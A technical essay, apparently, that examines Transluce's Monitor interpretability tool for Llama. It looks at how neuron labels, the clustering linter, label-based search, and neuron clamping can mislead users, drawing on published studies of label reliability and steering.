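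The filter makes the list much easier to read, but it removes neurons based on their labels rather than their effects, and users never see which ones it removed. Suppose Llama cuts an answer short mainly because of a neuron with a label about full stops. The attribution ranking could place this neuron first and the filter could still remove it, leaving a less important neuron at the top of the list.

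The filter may also remove some of the highest-scoring labels. The label that listed "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, far above average, but a person would probably call it uninteresting. OpenAI found that most of the GPT-2 neurons with very good explanations were dull. If Llama is similar, dropping dull labels makes the list more interesting but somewhat less accurate. Transluce could check this by comparing the average scores of the labels that the filter keeps and drops.

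Shortening a label also loses information. The full label of the reinforcement learning neuron includes examples such as "off-policy" and "confidence rate". It might be shortened to just "reinforcement learning", and a user would then not know that the neuron responds to particular technical terms.

Monitor's list is also incomplete before the filter runs. It contains only neurons, so it leaves out the attention heads that carry information from one token to another. And if the model stores a concept as a pattern across thousands of weakly active neurons, those neurons may all rank too low to appear. A user who finds no neuron related to a concept therefore can't conclude that Llama isn't using it.

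### Monitor's present status

Transluce published Monitor's code eight days after the launch, in a repository that also contains the label pipeline. Anyone who installs the software using the instructions in Transluce's *observatory* (2024) needs their own OpenAI and Anthropic access keys. The instructions don't include the number of neurons the system covers, so Choi and colleagues' count is still the best source for that.

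Monitor appears to get little maintenance. In August 2026, Transluce's GitHub page listed Monitor's repository as last updated on 16 March 2026, compared with 28 July for Docent's. Transluce's released weights for the explainer and the simulator date from 31 October 2024. Since then, Transluce has worked mostly on other projects, including Docent and a library for tracing circuits of neurons. However, a repository can be stable without frequent updates.

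It is unclear from the public code whether Transluce still runs Monitor as a public website. Dasdan and colleagues collected neuron and cluster lists from Monitor for their paper, dated October 2026, so it worked for outside researchers when they gathered their data. For a long project, running a separate copy would be safer, since a hosted version can change or disappear between experiments.

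## When do neuron labels and cluster summaries mislead?

A cluster name in Monitor is the result of several steps, from writing the neuron labels to summarising each cluster. A mistake at any step can make the name wrong, and a name can mislead even without a mistake.

### How the AI linter builds a cluster

The AI linter embeds the shortened label of each neuron that passed the ranking and the filter, then compares pairs of labels by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the labels have little in common.

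The linter then applies hierarchical clustering. Every label starts as a group of its own, and the linter repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It uses average linkage, which defines the similarity of two groups $A$ and $B$ as the mean over all pairs with one label from each:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{u \in A}\sum_{v \in B}\cos(u,v)$$

The linter stops merging groups at a cosine threshold of 0.6. If this threshold is a similarity, the linter merges two groups only when their average similarity is at least 0.6. GPT-4o mini then names each group and scores its coherence from 1 to 7. Monitor shows only groups with at least three neurons and a score of 3 or better.

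Suppose the list contains the labels "Bible verses", "religious scripture" and "chapter numbers". "Bible verses" has a similarity of 0.80 to "religious scripture" and 0.70 to "chapter numbers", and those two have a similarity of 0.55 to each other. The linter merges "Bible verses" with "religious scripture" first. The average similarity of "chapter numbers" to this pair is (0.70 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625, so it joins them, and the user sees a cluster of three, perhaps named "biblical references". With a threshold of 0.65, "chapter numbers" would have stayed out, and the user would have seen no cluster because the remaining pair would have been too small to show.

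This procedure selects neurons by their activations, but after that it uses only the text of their labels. Three wrong labels that are similar will form a cluster as easily as three correct ones, and nothing in their text would lead GPT-4o mini to call that cluster incoherent.

### Labels that don't hold up on other text

The best-known warning about exemplars predates model-written labels for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and looked at single coordinates of its final state. They call these coordinates neurons, but these are not the feed-forward units that Monitor labels. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

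The sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly differed between text collections. In Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs; in question-answering passages, they began with the dates of historical events; and in novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A label based on only one collection would be specific and plausible, but wrong for the others.

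Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from coordinates, compared with 4 of the 29 randomly drawn sets. Each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. But the annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. A clear pattern in a unit's top-ranked sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit stands for the concept they share.

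Choi and colleagues drew exemplars from both chat and web text, which should reduce the problem, but a user can easily type something unlike most of either. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested how much this matters for Neuronpedia's labels of SAE features in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Karne selected features with labels about content that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it. When the English sentence was reworded, these features failed to fire 14.8 percent of the time at layer 16 and 7.3 percent at layer 53. On Serbian versions, they failed 21.0 and 30.1 percent of the time at the same layers.

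Serbian has two alphabets, and a program can convert text from one to the other letter by letter. At layer 53 the features missed 25.6 percent of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6 percent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne acknowledges that a more general feature may have fired instead. If Llama's neurons behave in the same way, a Serbian user of Monitor might see no cluster for a topic that would produce one in English.

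### High scores and poor labels

High scores don't reliably filter out labels like these. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL whose GPT-4 labels had all scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, the researchers collected sentences that fitted the label and sentences that made the neuron fire. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the sentences that fitted their labels, and only half of the sentences that made them fire fitted the labels. Among these labels, higher scores did not predict better results (the correlation was −0.1).

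*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also explains how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". All its top passages contain "2000", so the label fits them. Only a passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a test with five random passages, such as Choi and colleagues' score, will include such a passage about 0.5 percent of the time.

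Other comparisons give similar results. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ranked 17 metrics for judging neuron descriptions on two GPT-2 models. Plain correlation came first on both. Correlation on a mixture of top and random passages, the kind Choi and colleagues used, came fifteenth. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on random passages than on the mixture. Choi and colleagues' average of 0.61 therefore probably overstates how well the labels fit ordinary text.

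Part of a label's score may not depend on the label. OpenAI's benchmark lists each neuron's strongest passages before the random ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that a rule that ignores the label and predicts activity in the first five passages scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, which used the label. The labels still carried some information, since scores in the same study fell close to zero when the scorer received shuffled labels.

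*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the weakest result for neuron labels. GPT-4o mini described each of 100 neurons, then used only its description to try to separate ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. It was right 56.5 percent of the time for an ordinary transformer, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 86.6 percent of the time for a model built so that few neurons are active at once. Transluce's labels probably do better than 56.5 percent, because they are the best of 25 attempts by a specially trained explainer. The test is still closer to what a Monitor user needs, because it includes passages on which the neuron was only moderately active.

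Checking labels by hand can also reveal that they are wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their own features and had a judge compare the descriptions with existing automatic labels. The researchers examined the cases the judge scored zero and traced 43.5 percent to poor original labels and 27 percent to clear mistakes by the trained model. These were the worst disagreements, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all labels is wrong.

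### Several meanings in one neuron, or none worth having

Some neurons have no single right label. *NeuronScope* counted an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron among the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about twice as many as in two smaller models. GPT-4o wrote broad descriptions from the exemplars and split them into single conditions, which a clustering algorithm grouped by meaning. Each group had its own label, improved over five rounds of revision, but the labels still scored only 0.39 to 0.52 on average.

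The count of meanings per neuron is probably too high, because some of the meanings overlap. One neuron in layer 5 has six "meanings" that all concern code, including the "#" that opens a Python comment, the plus sign in a list of file changes, and unfinished snippets. For another neuron, Transluce's label lists American college towns such as Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla. NeuronScope gives that neuron three labels, which are narrower and wider versions of the same idea: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The most frequently active neurons may also respond to more things than a typical neuron does.

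A neuron with only two real meanings can still mislead the AI linter. If the neuron responds to both Bible verses and sports scores but its label mentions only the Bible, the linter can put it in a religious cluster when it fires during a conversation about football.

A label can also be accurate but uninformative. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which can't have learned anything from text. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged whether marked tokens in new passages fitted the labels. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models.

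Scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, so the test could produce low scores. In the random copies, however, a token kept the same vector each time it appeared, and many features fired on just one or a few particular tokens, which made them easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they found that features of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The experiment used features rather than neurons, so it bears on Monitor only indirectly. Still, it means a high label score shows that a unit fires predictably but leaves open whether the model learned to do anything useful with it.

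### Clusters that arise by chance

Suppose every label is right. A cluster may still mean very little, because a long list of neurons will contain some with similar labels by chance. The Bible, which appears in one of Transluce's own demonstrations, makes a good example because Transluce counted the labels related to it: 3,990 out of about 917,000. If Monitor's list held 200 labels drawn at random, the expected number about the Bible would be

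$$\lambda = 200 \times \frac{3{,}990}{917{,}000} \approx 0.87$$

The actual number would vary from list to list, approximately following a Poisson distribution with this mean. The probability of three or more, enough for a cluster, is then

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-0.87}\left(1 + 0.87 + \frac{0.87^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.06$$

So about one random list in 17 would contain at least three Bible labels, enough to form a cluster. If 20 unrelated topics were each as common as the Bible, about 70 percent of random lists would contain three or more labels on at least one of them.

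The result depends heavily on how common the topic is and how long the list is:

| Labels on the topic | Three or more in a list of 200 | Three or more in a list of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| 3,990 (the Bible) | 6% | 37% |
| 7,980 | 25% | 81% |

A cluster about a rare topic is much less likely to arise by chance than a cluster of the same size about a common one, but Monitor requires at least three neurons in both cases.

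The 6 percent is too high in one respect, because three Bible-related labels may differ too much in wording to merge, or GPT-4o mini may give the group a poor score. But Monitor also removes uninteresting labels before it clusters the rest, which raises the probability. If the filter removed half of all labels and none about the Bible, the share of Bible labels would double, and the probability would rise to 25 percent.

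The larger problem is that Monitor selects neurons because of what is in the conversation, not at random. A chat about Genesis should produce a Bible cluster, which adds little to what the user can already read. Neurons also tend to fire together. Several may respond to the same name, or to numbers written with a colon, and if their labels all mention scripture, a train timetable might activate the whole group. Suppose Bible neurons fired only in groups of three. The average list would still contain 0.87 of them, or 0.29 groups, but about 25 percent of lists would contain at least one group. The 6 percent helps put a cluster of three in proportion, but it doesn't estimate how often Monitor shows a meaningless cluster.

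Transluce could measure the real rate by running Monitor on a few thousand ordinary conversations and recording every cluster. Next to each cluster, the interface could then show the share of those conversations that produced a cluster on the same topic at least as large. A user would probably treat a cluster that appears in 30 percent of conversations differently from one that appears in 0.1 percent. This should take fairly little compute, because the labels don't change and Transluce would need to embed each one only once.

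For a particular question, a small change to the prompt is a better comparison. In the berry session, the user could have asked how many *e*s are in "berry". If the clusters about currency and Indian cities had appeared again, "rs" probably wouldn't have been the cause. Dasdan and colleagues made this type of comparison when they counted ethics labels. The share was the same on trolley problems as on other moral prompts, so ethics labels in a trolley list are weak evidence of anything specific to trolley problems.

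### When the labels are right and the summary is not

The AI linter groups neurons with similar labels, but those neurons may do different things. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of neurons labelled "numerical values". One in an early layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might help compare two numbers. The linter can also separate neurons that work together. One neuron might respond to Texas and another to state capitals, and the two might together produce "Austin", but the linter would probably put them in different clusters.

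The same study tested whether neurons with suitable labels affect a model's answers on tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is". The researchers ran the model on a prompt about a different country, copied the activations of selected neurons into the original run, and checked whether the answer changed to the other capital. They chose the neurons by how well GPT-4 had scored a relevant label, by how closely their activations tracked the right words, or at random. On most tasks, though not on numbers, the neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as the random ones. The neurons chosen by their activations changed it much more often on every task. These were 2023 labels for GPT-2 XL, and Transluce's are probably better, but the comparison shows that labels can lose information that the activations contain, and the AI linter works from the labels.

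The study also suggests that a large cluster isn't much better evidence than a small one. The researchers fitted a weighted sum of neurons to predict whether a sentence contained a concept. With one neuron, the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 when they chose the neuron by its label and 0.29 when they chose it at random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so the random neurons together predicted the concept almost as well as those chosen by label.

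A cluster's name also hides differences among its neurons. A cluster named "Biblical references" might contain one neuron far above its normal range and four that are barely active, or two with good labels and three with poor ones. In the attribution ranking, one neuron may have made the chosen token more likely and another less likely.

Users might also read too much into similar labels on five neurons. The same explainer wrote all five and could have made the same mistake each time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people working independently. Feldhus and Kopf note that such descriptions change with the prompt and with the model that writes them, and that the models often produce overly broad summaries. Broad labels are probably also more similar to each other than specific ones, so they would be more likely to end up in a cluster. The blog Astral Codex Ten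 gives an informal example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to religion.

A list of cluster names also makes it easy to tell a story about the model's reasoning. In the berry session, the names suggested that Llama had read "rs" as rupees. This may be right, but a user who sees twenty names will naturally pick the two or three that explain the error and ignore the rest, which could support many other explanations. If Llama had given the right answer, the user might have ignored the currency cluster.

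There is little evidence on how accurate model-written cluster names are. The closest evidence in Feldhus and Kopf's survey concerns tools that group documents. One of them, LLooM, uses embeddings and clustering to extract concepts from text, and the survey reports that LLooM's results agree better with people's judgments of similarity and topic quality. This is encouraging for the naming step, but people can check the name of a document group by reading the documents. The name of a neuron cluster can summarize the neurons' labels perfectly and still describe the neurons badly.

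Transluce could test this by giving its simulator the cluster's name in place of each neuron's own label. The drop in score would measure how much information the summary lost. Shuffling the names between clusters would give a baseline. If a name scored no better than a shuffled one, it would give users no information about when its neurons fire. Such a test matters even more for later tools that generate free text directly from activations, because that text can include made-up details.

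### How much does checking the neurons help?

Monitor handles some of these problems well because users can check a cluster's name by opening the cluster, reading each neuron's label, and then looking at that neuron's exemplars. This will expose clusters whose neurons have little in common and labels that are much vaguer than the exemplar passages. A chat window offers no similar way to check a model's own account of its answer.

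Checking 20 clusters of five neurons would take an hour and 40 minutes at one minute per neuron. Most users will probably check only the clusters that surprise them or that they plan to act on, so they would be less likely to find mistakes in clusters that fit what they already believe.

Checking a label against its exemplars also works poorly when the exemplars are the source of the error. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators read the passages with the strongest activations and looked for a pattern, as a careful Monitor user would, and they found patterns in 82 percent of the sets from random directions. Someone who checks the neuron labelled "the years 2000 and 2001" will see passages about 2000 and find nothing wrong. The exemplars also don't show what the neuron responds to at the moderate activations it may have in the current conversation.

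Exemplars also can't show how often the same cluster appears in unrelated conversations or which neurons the filter removed. A user could open every neuron in a "biblical references" cluster, find that all the labels are accurate, and still not know whether the cluster is a coincidence.

Monitor could make checking more useful by showing, for each neuron, passages that activate it about as strongly as the current conversation does, along with passages that fit the label but don't activate it. A user could then see that "2001" does nothing. Passages in several languages would help with the failures that Karne found. Software could also do some of the checking, as in ELIA, a later interface that automatically fact-checks its explanations.

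## How does search by meaning find neurons, and what does it miss?

The AI linter groups the neurons that stood out in a conversation by comparing their labels with one another. Monitor's search instead compares labels with words the user types, so it can find neurons for a concept whether or not they were active. In the berry session, the user could have typed "Indian currency" instead of picking a cluster.

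### Matching a query to labels

Monitor embeds the query the same way as the labels and returns the neurons whose label vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query vector. If every vector has length one, the cosine similarity of a query vector $q$ and a label vector $\ell$ is their dot product, $q \cdot \ell$.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about money and the second for how much it is about India. The query "Indian currency" would be roughly (0.71, 0.71), and three labels might compare with it as follows:

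| Label | Vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| "the Indian rupee" | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.99 |
| "cities in India" | (0.10, 0.99) | 0.77 |
| "foreign exchange rates" | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.71 |

The search correctly ranks the rupee neuron first, but if it returned two neurons, the second would be the one for cities, which has almost nothing to do with money. A label can still score well by matching half of a query when the embedding vectors are real ones, even though these have far more numbers and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

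*D-Scope* (2026) describes a search tool for the features of an image generator and reports this problem with the query "red dress", which can return features for red things or for dresses. The tool compares the query with a reference such as "dress" to bring out the redness. This helps someone who wants to recolour a dress, but it wouldn't help find "the Indian rupee". Subtracting the vector for "currency", (1.00, 0.00), from the query in the example above moves "cities in India" to first place with a cosine of 0.88 and lowers "the Indian rupee" to 0.51.

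The wording of a query also matters. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool for SAE features of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The paper gives the example of "interest", which could mean a financial rate, a hobby or attention. The tool has GPT-4o suggest clearer wordings, and in one session it expanded "plant" to "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The new query had more close matches, which the user took as a sign that it was better, but it may have had more only because it was phrased more like a label. Model-written labels often use stock phrases, and more than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain "related to", according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

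### What a fixed cutoff does

Monitor selects the 500 closest neurons, about 0.1 percent of the model's neurons, when a user wants to turn a concept down, and the 50 closest when the user wants to turn it up. These numbers are the same for every concept, although some concepts have thousands of labels and others have hardly any.

Two measures show what this does. Recall is the share of all the relevant labels that the search returns, and precision is the share of the returned labels that are relevant. If $n$ labels are relevant and the search returns $k$, then even a perfect ranking can't do better than

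$$\text{recall} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{precision} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{n}{k}\right)$$

A search that returns 500 labels can find at most 12.5 percent of the 3,990 labels related to the Bible. If only 20 labels are relevant to a concept, the search still returns 500, so at least 480 are irrelevant.

| Relevant labels | Best recall, top 500 | Best precision, top 500 | Best recall, top 50 | Best precision, top 50 |
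|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 4% | 100% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| 3,990 (the Bible) | 12.5% | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |

The ranking only measures how closely a label's wording resembles the query, so the neuron with the 3,000th closest label could affect the answer more than the neuron with the closest. Low recall may not matter much if the top 500 neurons account for most of the effect on the answer, but the ranking can't establish that they do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also suggests that a concept can depend on many neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the fifth of first-layer neurons whose activations best tracked a concept accounted for about 80 percent of the layer's effect on the answer. That fifth still included hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

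Returning more units isn't a reliable fix either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking SAE features for steering, and the success rate did not keep rising with the number of features under any of them. The researchers also replaced the lower half of a list with random picks from around the cutoff. For a list of 100, this would mean keeping the top 50 and drawing the other 50 from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed lists worked better than the originals. The rankings used importance scores rather than label similarity, but there is little reason to expect a ranking based on labels to be more exact.

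A search tool could return every neuron above a minimum similarity instead of a fixed number of neurons, although a good minimum for one query may be too strict for another. Li and colleagues show the user a chart of the similarities of the top 2,000 features. Such a chart could show whether a query has a few close matches followed by a sharp drop or only a long run of mediocre ones, which a list of 500 neurons does not show.

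### Finding units without labels

One advantage of a keyword search like LM-Debugger's is that it can return no results, while search by meaning always returns some. A user who searches for "rupee" and gets nothing learns that no neuron has the word in its token list.

Neuronpedia can search without labels by running text through the model. A later addition lists the top features for each token (Lin, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, 2025). Running text takes more computing than comparing vectors, and it adds about ten seconds of loading time when the result isn't already saved, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025).

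A search that runs text through the model can find units whose labels are wrong or missing. In March 2025, Neuronpedia's public data included more than 60 million units and more than 50 million labels, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). If these rounded figures are about right, some 10 million units had no label, or more if some units had several, and a search by label can't return any of these unlabeled units.

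Searching for units that fire on a given text also returns many that fire for reasons unrelated to the concept. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user found a feature for superheroes by searching labels, then asked which other features fired on names like Superman and Batman. Three did, but they belonged to clusters named technical, medical and scientific, and the one the user opened fired on a wide range of unrelated text. The user found a better match nearby on the tool's map of labels, a feature that fired on Harry Potter and other entertainment franchises but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

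Running text is also a good way to check the results of a label search. The "plant" search returned a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics", but one of its exemplars used "plant" to mean a factory. The user typed in new sentences and found that the feature responded to the word "plant" as well as to the botanical meaning. Someone who turned this feature down to remove gardening from a model's answers might also affect answers about power plants.

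A third approach starts from labelled examples, as *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does for objects in an image generator. The method generates pictures of, say, horses, and a separate model marks the region each horse covers. Features rank higher if they take up a larger share of the total activation in horse regions than in the regions of other objects. A simple classifier then tries to tell horse patches from background using only the top few features. The method keeps the smallest number of features that reaches 95 percent of the accuracy of a classifier using all of them, so the number varies by concept, up to a limit of 64.

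For a language model, the equivalent would be a set of sentences that contain the concept and a set that don't. Putting these sets together takes more work than typing two words, but it would probably give better results, since activations were a far better guide to influential neurons in GPT-2 XL than labels were.

### SemanticLens

Another way to avoid bad labels is to search the exemplars directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify images. For each neuron, the method takes about 30 of the images that activate it most and crops each one to the part that matters. It then embeds the crops with a model that places images and text in the same space, and averages the results into one vector. A user can search with words or a picture, and no one has to write a label.

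The score also corrects for matches that mean nothing. For a query $q$ and a neuron with vector $\vartheta$, it is

$$\cos(q, \vartheta) - \cos(q_0, \vartheta)$$

where $q_0$ is an empty query, such as a text template with no concept filled in. A neuron that does no better on the query than on the empty template probably has nothing to do with the concept. With this baseline, Dreyer and colleagues could report that a widely used classifier, ResNet50v2, had no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. A search that returns its top 500 can't give this answer.

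Some matches were useful for auditing. A search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and the dark-skin neuron contributed to the model's classification of steel drums. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs, which earlier researchers had found more or less by chance.

But a search only covers the concepts a user thinks of. When Dreyer and colleagues examined how the classifier recognised oxen, some of the important neurons matched none of the concepts on their list. They looked at the exemplars by hand and found that these neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which were common in the training photographs of oxen. They had selected the neurons by their importance to the classifier's answer, which is closer to Monitor's attribution ranking than to its search.

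SemanticLens still depends on exemplars, so it has the weaknesses that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in them. Averaging also blurs a polysemantic neuron, since the average of a Bible verse and a sports score may be close to neither. Two neurons can also have similar exemplars but do different jobs. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes of a zebra and a striped boarfish, which are close in meaning but might play very different roles in a model that has to tell the two animals apart.

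### How accurate is search by label?

There seems to be no published measurement of precision and recall for Monitor's own search. The nearest test is the comparison with random neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, because its researchers chose neurons by how similar their labels were to a given description, which is what a label search does. The full results for detecting a concept show the advantage of choosing by label shrinking with each increase in the number of neurons:

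| Neurons | F1, most similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The researchers think the search had found most of the relevant neurons by then. If so, neurons far down a list of 500 may be hardly better than random ones, at least for a narrow concept. However, these are older labels for an older model.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence for label search, which it uses to find documents by properties such as tone. The method starts with 61,521 labelled SAE features from Llama 3.3 70B and keeps those whose labels match the query. A language model drops the irrelevant features and reranks the rest, and the documents that activate the remaining features come first. This did as well as or better than the other retrieval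 methods tested, so the labels must have led to many of the right features. The filtering step could be added to Monitor with little extra computation, and it would help most with rare concepts, where most of the 500 matches are wrong. But the test only required features that detect a property, and Monitor's users also want features that change what Llama writes.

### What a unit detects and what it promotes

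Transluce's labels leave out which words a neuron makes more likely, and these can be completely different from the words that make it fire. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both for SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2.

They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplified the feature, and looked at which of the 20 tokens then ranked highest among the model's predictions. If $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they computed

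$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and the output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the expected words.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl with messy hair. Its input score was 0 because none of the tokens that activated it most strongly were on its list of "hair" words. A label based on the text that activates it most strongly might not mention hair, and a search for "hair" would then miss the feature even though amplifying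 it can make the model write about hair.

Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the model mostly detected input, while those in the last third mostly promoted output. When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of expected words in a short continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

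AxBench is a fairer test, rating steered answers on whether they include the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 multiplied the average rating by about 1.9 at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with AxBench's published ratings of 0.191 and 0.140, not with their own unfiltered run. The benchmark pairs each concept with a feature, so the filter presumably also removed the concepts whose features worked badly, which alone would raise the average. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

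Arad and colleagues tested one feature at a time and didn't test neurons, so we can't tell how much an output score would help Monitor, which changes up to 500 neurons at once. Trying it would take little compute, because the score needs only one run of the model per unit. The score would probably help more with turning concepts up than with turning them down. Transluce's labels describe what neurons detect, which is what a user needs to stop Llama from reading "rs" in a question as rupees, but getting Llama to talk about rupees requires neurons that promote the word.

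Labels could also describe effects from the start. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) has a model describe each feature of an image network by what changes when the feature is steered, and makes these descriptions searchable. Searches for depth and perspective found features for both in a network that, according to earlier work, shouldn't have had them, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Doing the same for Llama would mean steering each of its neurons, probably at several strengths. The labels would also include any side effects of the steering.

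## What happens when a user clamps neurons, and what else changes?

After a search returns a list of neurons, or the user picks a cluster, Monitor can turn all of those neurons down or up at once. It changes their activations by a fixed rule and runs Llama again with the new values.

### The clamping rule

Monitor sets each chosen neuron, at each chosen token, to a strength multiplied by the neuron's own extreme quantile, the same value that it uses to rank activations. The new activation is

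$$a_i' = \begin{cases} s\,q_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ and } q_i \text{ have the same sign} \\ a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at that token, $s$ is the strength, and $q_i$ is the quantile on the side that the label describes. If the label describes the neuron's negative activations, $q_i$ is negative.

The sign condition matters because each neuron has two labels, one for each sign. A user who wants less of the Pacific Northwest can turn down the negative side of the neuron for Portland and Puget Sound without changing the neuron's value on tokens where it is positive.

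Monitor's default strength is 0 for turning a concept down and 0.5 for turning it up. If a neuron has a quantile of 4.0 and the user turns its concept up, Monitor sets the neuron to 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0. An activation of 0.3 rises to 2.0, but an activation of −0.3 stays the same. An activation of 3.0 falls to 2.0, so turning a concept up can weaken a neuron on the tokens where it was responding most strongly.

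When a user strengthens a concept found by search, Monitor holds up to 50 neurons at half their high-quantile activations on every prompt token, including "the" and the question mark. Ordinary text almost never activates so many of them this strongly at once. If each of the 50 neurons reached that level on one token in 1,000, an average token would have 0.05 of them there, compared with up to 50 under Monitor. Neurons for the same concept tend to fire together, so a passage about the concept would have more of them active, but probably not all 50 and not on every word.

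Turning a concept down changes 500 neurons, but most of them are probably close to zero already. If a neuron's activation is 0.1 and its quantile is 4.0, turning it down moves it by 0.1 and turning it up moves it by 1.9. Turning a concept up therefore usually disturbs each neuron much more than turning it down.

Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, $v_i$, to the residual stream, so clamping neurons in one layer changes the stream at a token directly by

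$$\Delta h = \sum_i (a_i' - a_i)\,v_i$$

Clamping neurons changes the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input, so neurons the user didn't choose also take new values. Attention carries the change to later tokens, so clamping neurons only on the prompt can still change the reply.

### Why clamping can break the text

Training fits a model's later layers to the residual streams that its earlier layers produce. Raising 50 related neurons on every token creates a stream unlike those, so training never corrected how the model responds to it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that adding to a feature may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" from the model's perspective.

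Clamping also removes information. A rupee neuron might normally be high on "rupee" and near zero on "the", and later layers could use that difference. If Monitor holds the neuron at 2.0 on both tokens, its value no longer distinguishes them.

Many neurons affect more than the behavior a user wants to change. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post about steering individual neurons in Google's Gemma-2-2B, describes most of that model's MLP neurons as dense (active on much of the text the model reads) and polysemantic (having several meanings). Turning such a neuron down for one of its meanings may damage answers that depend on another, and the user could not tell this from the neuron's label.

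The neurons' effects also add up. If each of 50 neurons adds a vector of length 1 and the vectors are all perpendicular, their sum has a length of about 7 (the square root of 50). If the vectors all point the same way, the sum has a length of 50. Neurons with similar labels probably fall somewhere in between. Monitor's strength setting doesn't adjust for this difference, so a strength that is harmless for one concept may ruin the text for another.

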